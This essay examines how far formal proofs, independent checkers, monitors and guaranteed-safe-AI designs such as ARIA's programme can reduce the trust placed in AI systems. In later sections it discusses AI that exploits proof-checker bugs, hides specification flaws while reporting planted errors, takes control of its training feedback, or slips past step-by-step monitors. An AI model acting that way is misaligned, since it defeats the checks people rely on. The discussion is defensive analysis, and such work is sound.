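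A 1% doubt about the formal statement is 200 times the 0.005% doubt left by two partly overlapping kernels. Assuming pessimistically that the proof is bad, the total doubt is 1.1% with one kernel and 1.005% with two. A third kernel could remove at most another 0.005 percentage points, while a second reader with an even chance of catching an error in the statement would remove 0.5.

### Why separately written programs fail together

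The case for letting several versions of a program vote assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more.

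Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Drawing the programmers from two universities didn't prevent this, since the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's first analysis all involved programs from both.

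Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that when one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails only on a random tenth of those. Each program fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates.

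Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating what the experiment involved. The original paper warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and it didn't conclude that voting never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and got 48 acceptable programs, written in three languages by agents running models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that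 contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting can remove a mistake only if just one of the three programs makes it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when one model had written all the programs. No combination beat the best model on its own. Several of the models were small or old, so the figures may differ for current ones.

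These experiments suggest that a 5% overlap between two kernels could be optimistic. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs where the two were written in different languages and each failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Proof checkers have been tested and attacked far more than these programs, but the people who write them also work from a common description of Lean's logic and find the same parts of it difficult.

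### One tested system and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one, A, has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup, B, is hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor estimates how often A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and the probability that B is imperfect, meaning it has any fault that could ever stop it from shutting down the reactor.

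The pair fails only if A fails in this emergency and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would shut down the reactor. Whether B is perfect is fixed by its design, so an emergency that makes A more likely to fail doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect. If the assessor knows the two probabilities, the chance of both is therefore their product. If A fails in one emergency in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails with probability at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The true probability may be lower, because the calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

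The result depends on several conditions:

- Either system can make the reactor safe without the other, and they share almost no equipment.
- The failure rate for A comes from tests that represent real emergencies, with a reliable way of judging the results.
- The 1% for B covers every dangerous fault, including a wrong specification. A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence of perfection but doesn't establish it.
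- Nothing gives the assessor a reason to doubt both systems at once.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate probability, C, for faults common to both systems. British guidance for nuclear plants recommends never claiming that C is below 0.00001. With that value, the total is 0.000011, over 90% of which comes from common faults.

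An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had such a fault. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers to control the fuel pumps and used the one it rated healthier, but that computer couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of what made a control computer healthy. Checking each computer against its own requirements would probably not have helped, because the mistake was in the requirements.

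The same reasoning could apply to a pair of Lean kernels, with nanoda, which has been tested, as A and con-leche, which has a consistency proof, as B. Both must accept a proof, so either can stop a bad one. The 1% would have to include errors in con-leche's compiler, and C would include an inconsistency in Lean's logic. The drawback of using two systems is that either kernel may reject a good proof, just as either reactor safety system may cause an unnecessary shutdown.

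Assessors who aren't sure of the two probabilities can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a rule that Littlewood and Rushby quote from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is also below one in 10,000. The claims multiply to one in 100 million and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

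### What repeated attempts do

Even a very low error rate gives limited protection against a prover that can make many attempts. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a million, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100,000 independent bad attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. After a million attempts, the chance is about 63%. Resubmitting the same file doesn't count as an independent attempt, because a kernel will normally return the same result, but an AI system working on a hard theorem can produce many different failed proofs.

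How far to trust an accepted attempt also depends on how often the prover is right. Let α be the share of attempts that are correct and ε the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and assume that it accepts every correct one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted attempt is wrong as

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With an ε of one in a million, about 0.1% of accepted attempts are wrong if one attempt in 1,000 is correct. If only one attempt in a million is correct, half of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the statement is false, every accepted attempt is wrong. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence for a theorem that the prover can rarely prove. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a similar model to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

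More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they don't increase the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that if the system picks at random among the accepted answers, its success rate on a given task levels off at that share. Weaker ways of choosing are limited in the same way. Given enough tries, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them.

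Adding more AI judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. On another set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Suppose that half of all answers are right and each judge accepts 95% of those. Half of the wrong answers fool each judge 70% of the time, and the rest never do. Of the answers that a single judge accepts, 73% are right. A majority vote of many judges accepts almost all the right answers, but also almost all the wrong answers that can fool a judge, so the share falls to 67%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for such a drop on these mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

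All these calculations assume that the checker has a fixed error rate, which is not true when somebody deliberately looks for a flaw. A kernel may accept one honest mistake in a million, but a person who knows of a bug can write a bad proof that it accepts every time. The false Collatz proof got past two kernels at once. A clean test record gives little reassurance against deliberate attempts, because the 3/n rule applies only to inputs like those in the test.

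B, the possibly perfect system, still offers some protection. If an attacker can always fool A, A's failure rate is effectively 1, and the pair's failure probability is at most the 1% chance that B is imperfect, plus C. That is far worse than one in a million, but it doesn't rise with the number of attempts, because an attacker can't find a flaw in B if B has none. This is a good reason to prefer a kernel with a correctness proof to another tested one when the proofs being checked may be malicious.

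### What guessed numbers are worth

Most of these inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how often people choose the wrong property for a new system. Littlewood and Rushby admitted that they had little idea what probabilities of imperfection assessors would give in practice, because nobody had experience of estimating them.

Informed people can also disagree widely. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year. The writer expects one will, and the other party doesn't. In the Collatz case, anyone who reviewed the proof could see the cheating, but that is one example, and its author wasn't seriously trying to deceive anybody.

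Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify precise numbers for their safety case. They proposed using language models as a panel of experts, partly so that others could reproduce the estimates. This might make the estimates more consistent, but they can still be wrong, especially since different models often make the same mistakes.

Quoting the 7.1% for the sorting program as its chance of failure would therefore be a mistake. The exercise is more useful for deciding which doubt to reduce next, because that decision can be right even if the guesses are far off. Suppose each guess could be three times too high or too low. The doubt about the checker could then be as high as 0.3%, and the doubt about the choice of property as low as 1%. A reviewer with an even chance of noticing a wrong property would still remove half a percentage point, while a second kernel could remove at most 0.3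 points. Other comparisons are less certain. The doubt about the statement could be as low as 0.33%, and then a second kernel might remove more doubt than a second reader. It is also unclear whether the choice of property or the model of the machine is the greater worry, since the guesses of 3% and 2% could easily be the other way round.

Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how much they affect confidence in the conclusion, how likely they are to prove justified and how much work it would take to resolve them. Comparing the installed sorting program with the verified version takes minutes and could remove most of a 0.5% doubt. It makes sense to do that before a long study of the processor, even though the doubt about the model is four times as large.

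The ranking will be different for other claims. If an AI system has made a million attempts at a famous conjecture, and many mathematicians have already read the formal statement, the checker may be the largest remaining source of doubt. Checking the proof with another kernel is then probably the best use of the next few minutes.

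## How small the remaining trust can be for advanced AI

Extra kernels and careful readers work well for a proof because people can write down exactly what it should prove. Many other uses of AI can't be specified that exactly, so more of the trust has to rest on models, tests and people.

| Use of AI | What people can state exactly | What is left to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a short theorem | The theorem and the definitions it uses | The wording of the theorem, the kernels, and whoever ran them |
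| Writing a program with a short specification | What the program should output | The wording and completeness of the specification, the proof tools, and the machine |
| Controlling a physical process | Limits on a few measurable quantities | The choice of limits, a model of the process, the sensors and equipment, and the proof tools |
| Acting as a general agent | Very little | The agent's training, its tests and monitors, and the company that runs them |

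### Theorems and programs

For Fermat's Last Theorem, AI agents wrote 13 million lines of proof, but a reader has to trust only the one line stating the theorem, its definitions and the kernels that check the proof. It doesn't matter how capable the agents were or what they were trying to do, unless they could exploit bugs in every kernel at once. Models are getting better at finding these bugs, so the kernels have to keep improving too.

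A proof about a program usually stops at some layer, such as the source code, and users have to trust the layers below. One remedy is to prove those layers correct too and join the proofs, as Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala did for a program and a processor. If someone did this for every layer, users would still have to trust the specification at the top, the physical chip at the bottom and the proof checker.

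The main obstacle has been the amount of work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods used a fleet of AI agents to attempt such a stack. It concludes that at the speed AI works, verification becomes essential to productivity instead of being extra work. The paper reports one expert's experience and does not claim that others could repeat it.

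Companies are working on separate layers of the stack. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. SF-Tensor is describing the low-level language of Nvidia's chips in Lean, so that people can prove things about the programs that run on them.

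Cheaper proofs don't help with a specification that leaves something out, such as the one that let a sorting program return the empty list.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A physical process needs another ingredient, because whether a command is safe depends on its effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems with three additional parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
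- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

Suppose an AI system runs the pump for a town's water tank, and the water must stay between 20 and 100 centimetres deep. According to the world model, a running pump adds 5 centimetres a minute and the town uses between 0 and 3. Every minute the AI proposes to run the pump or leave it off. The verifier allows "on" if the water is at most 95 centimetres deep, and "off" if it is at least 23.

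With the pump on, the level rises by 2 to 5 centimetres, so it can't pass 100. With the pump off, it falls by at most 3, so it can't drop below 20. At every permitted depth, at least one choice is allowed, so the water stays within the limits forever if the model is right. Between 23 and 95 centimetres the AI can choose freely, perhaps based on the price of electricity. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the gate that its commands must pass through.

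The model also accounts for people's behaviour without predicting it, by allowing the town to use any amount from 0 to 3 centimetres. Dalrymple and colleagues call this nondeterminism, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in that range.

The remaining risk is that the model is wrong. A main could burst and drain the tank faster than the model allows, or the depth sensor could stick. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is one in a million, the tank stays safe for a day with probability at least 99.86%, but the bound for a year is only 59%.

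They therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and monitoring whether the model still fits. If the water fell by 4 centimetres in a minute, the monitor would hand control to a simpler backup system. The backup needs its own specification because switching off a moving car's controller, for example, would be dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

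| Part | Bottom of the scale | An intermediate level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
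| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that looks inside the system | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A developer can mix levels, for example by modelling a sensor very strictly and its human users more loosely.

A specification can also apply to a whole system when nobody can write one for its parts. For example, formally defining what counts as recognizing a pedestrian is very hard, but saying that a car must not hit anyone is much easier.

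### The "only path" claim

Dalrymple and colleagues see their approach as part of a portfolio that also includes testing. A year earlier, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that mathematical proof was the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human experts at any task.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" proposes that powerful AI systems run only as code that carries a proof of its own safety, on hardware that won't run anything else. Secure chips would also check that a formal rule is satisfied before a drone, a robot or a DNA synthesizer could act. A terrorist group trying to release a virus would then be stopped at several points. The design software wouldn't produce the virus, the data centre wouldn't run uncertified software, the synthesizer wouldn't make the DNA and the drones wouldn't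 take off.

Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They expect networks to discover useful methods, which other AI systems would then rewrite as ordinary, provable code. Today's leading models are still neural networks, so this part of the plan is far from being put into practice.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that only proof is enough on Gödel's completeness theorem, not his incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful AI may well find that way.

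This is right in principle, because someone could prove a true property of a finite machine by checking all its states. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A true property might have no proof short enough to write down, or people might not have found one yet. So the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe, though it is a good reason for caution if the attacker is much better than people at finding flaws.

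Tegmark and Omohundro also say that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. That is true within the model that a proof assumes, but row-hammer attacks change memory in a way that the usual models rule out.

### What ARIA changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

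AI then improved faster than ARIA had expected. ARIA had been about to pick teams to train specialized AI systems for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would more likely than not have selected none of them, because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the same abilities soon. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved £18 million into a general toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof.

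It also cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which proved false. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives another reason in its revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

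This is a large change in what the proofs are for. A gatekeeper limits what a particular AI system can do, and works only if the system's owner installs it. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, protects a power station or water system against any attacker, including an AI whose owner ignores safety. There is also better evidence that the firewall can work. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

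In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists funding for the builders as open, while several of the theory projects have closed. One team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. The toolkit was fully funded but still under development in May 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027. So ARIA hasn't yet shown that its approach can safely control a complicated physical system with advanced AI.

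### Modelling people and defining harm

The water tank is easy to model, but critics doubt that the method extends to the dangers people worry about most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) considers a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it can't make anything harmful, and argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

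The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would fill about 1.4 billion one-terabyte disks.

Dickson also thinks some harms have no clear definition. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up. Even a perfect model of the world wouldn't settle whether such a photograph counts as misinformation.

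Dickson illustrates what formal methods do achieve with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in its onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but proved nothing about the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

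One reply to Dickson's objection is to make a narrower claim. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose synthesizers that can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine could refuse any order that contains a long stretch of DNA from a listed virus. Developers can state that rule exactly and prove that the software follows it. But the rule wouldn't stop a new virus, or a customer who splits an order into short pieces. Dickson's objection also applies fully to a more ambitious system that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which would verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit.

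Another reply is to use cautious models that allow for a range of possibilities, as the water tank model does with demand. This works when the range is narrow. If a chatbot's world model allowed for any reaction to a message, the verifier could never approve one, because somebody might react by hurting someone. The verifier can approve useful messages only if the model excludes some reactions, and users then have to trust that those reactions won't happen.

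*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every output that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has, because some compliant outputs are too complex. A sound verifier would therefore have to refuse some safe outputs, but it still wouldn't approve unsafe ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. That seems right, but it supports a modest version of their proposal, because even an explicit assumption gives no guarantee if it is false.

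Omohundro replied in comments on Dickson's essay that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Untrusted AI could then propose a design with a proof, and a simple, trusted checker would accept or reject it. Dickson had doubted that AI would help with modelling in time, but accepted that it would probably help with proofs. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still called reliable world models hard to build.

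Another commenter asked how anyone could specify that a program does no damage elsewhere. The program might send a series of ordinary requests to an old database server and accidentally trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every system on the internet that the program might reach. It is easier to prove that one's own server resists bad requests, and Omohundro said he was focusing on this kind of protection. But an AI could act outside the protected systems, and he agreed that a hidden, hostile AI was potentially a huge problem.

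### A proof with every answer

An organization can also check each answer instead of proving something about the AI that produced it. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) call this proof-carrying output in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. A named authority publishes a precise rule φ, which a computer can apply to a set of signed inputs x and an answer y. The answer complies if φ(x, y) = 1, and the AI has to supply a proof that its answer complies.

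Suppose the rule sets a tax of 20% on income above £10,000. Given a signed statement showing £30,000 in income, the AI answers that the tax is £4,000 and attaches a proof, which an independent program checks. The user doesn't need to know how the AI reached its answer.

Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, time and checker version. The record goes in a ledger that nobody can edit later. The commitment hides its contents until an audit, but the user can't then substitute another answer or claim to have used a different version of the rule.

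Avni and colleagues built versions for tax, for driving rules in autonomous vehicles and for explaining recommendations. Their guarantee doesn't cover whether the inputs are genuine, whether the rule is right, or any answer in free-form prose. A forged income statement would therefore produce a valid proof of the wrong tax. The method suits decisions that already follow written rules, but it doesn't cover a tax adviser's judgment about whether a client should start a company.

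### When AI writes the specification and the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. They also want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. AI already has a larger role than they propose, since Claude models wrote the con-leche kernel under close supervision and language models often draft specifications.

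Suppose one AI system writes the specification, program, tests and proof for a sorting task. The specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, and the tests check only that. The program always returns the empty list, so it passes the tests, and even a correct checker accepts the proof that it meets the specification. If the AI also wrote the checker, the checker might accept an invalid proof. This is a common-cause failure, because the parts agree only through their shared author's mistake or intention.

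*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI can help produce formal evidence, but that people must be able to inspect it independently. In the sorting example, that means keeping at least four things outside the AI's influence.

| What to keep outside | How to do it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | People write or approve the statement before the AI starts work, and the final check compares it with their stored copy. | An AI that helped with the wording may have steered them. |
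| The checker | Other people write or verify it and run it on a machine that the AI can't change. | The AI may find a bug in it. |
| Facts about the world | Test cases and measurements come from sources that the AI can't edit. | The AI may recognize the tests and behave differently elsewhere. |
| The decision to use the result | Only a person or a simple separate program can install the software. | The person may approve it without reading. |

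The goal is the hardest part to protect because people have to understand it. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. These can run to thousands of lines even for a cryptographic library, and a world model for a power grid could be much longer. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

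An AI can safely help by pointing out flaws in a specification, because a person can check the flaws it reports. If it reports that a sorting specification accepts the empty list as a sorted version of 3, 1, 2, a person can confirm this in seconds without trusting the AI. If it reports no problems, the person learns much less, because the AI may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about it. A developer could ask another model to check the specification, or plant a few known errors and see whether the AI reports them. But different models miss many of the same flaws, and a deceptive AI might report the planted errors and hide its own.

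### An agent's general conduct

Nobody has a formal statement of how an AI agent should behave while it answers emails, writes software and advises people. Developers use written principles instead. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to follow a constitution that describes how they should act and why. Audits look for cases where the models don't follow it. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, a specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2 of 7, which they consider too low for a strong guarantee.

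Translating the principles into logic doesn't yet solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language are usually well-formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof based on them may give false assurance. Developers already use monitors that check an agent's actions as it works, but their guarantees cover only one step or a short stretch at a time. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For instance, an agent might cancel a customer's old booking before the monitor blocks it from making the new one.

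Users therefore have to trust that good behaviour in training and audits carries over to situations nobody tested. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system can fail to adopt a goal as intended even if its developers specified the goal correctly. For example, a system trained on people's feedback could learn to take control of the feedback instead of doing what people want. Researchers have observed similar failures in AI systems.

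Testing doesn't reliably reveal such gaps before release. Evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its launch.

Tegmark and Omohundro cite a paper showing that if training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, the model isn't safe against people who look for prompts that bring it out. All this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how well today's training generalises.

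Formal methods don't avoid this question entirely. Ammann lists it among the open problems of ARIA's programme, because the plan relies on AI agents to write models and proofs, and how much they can help depends partly on how reliable and well aligned they are. She isn't sure whether to assume advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk critical of guaranteed safe AI, supports using AI to write verified software but warns that this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. Verified software can still reduce how much people have to trust the AI. For example, a company whose agent handles its accounts can prove that the payment system accepts only transfers to approved suppliers, up to £5,000 a day, whatever the agent tries. The company still has to trust the agent's character with that £5,000 a day, and with its correspondence,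 because it can't prove that the agent's emails are honest.
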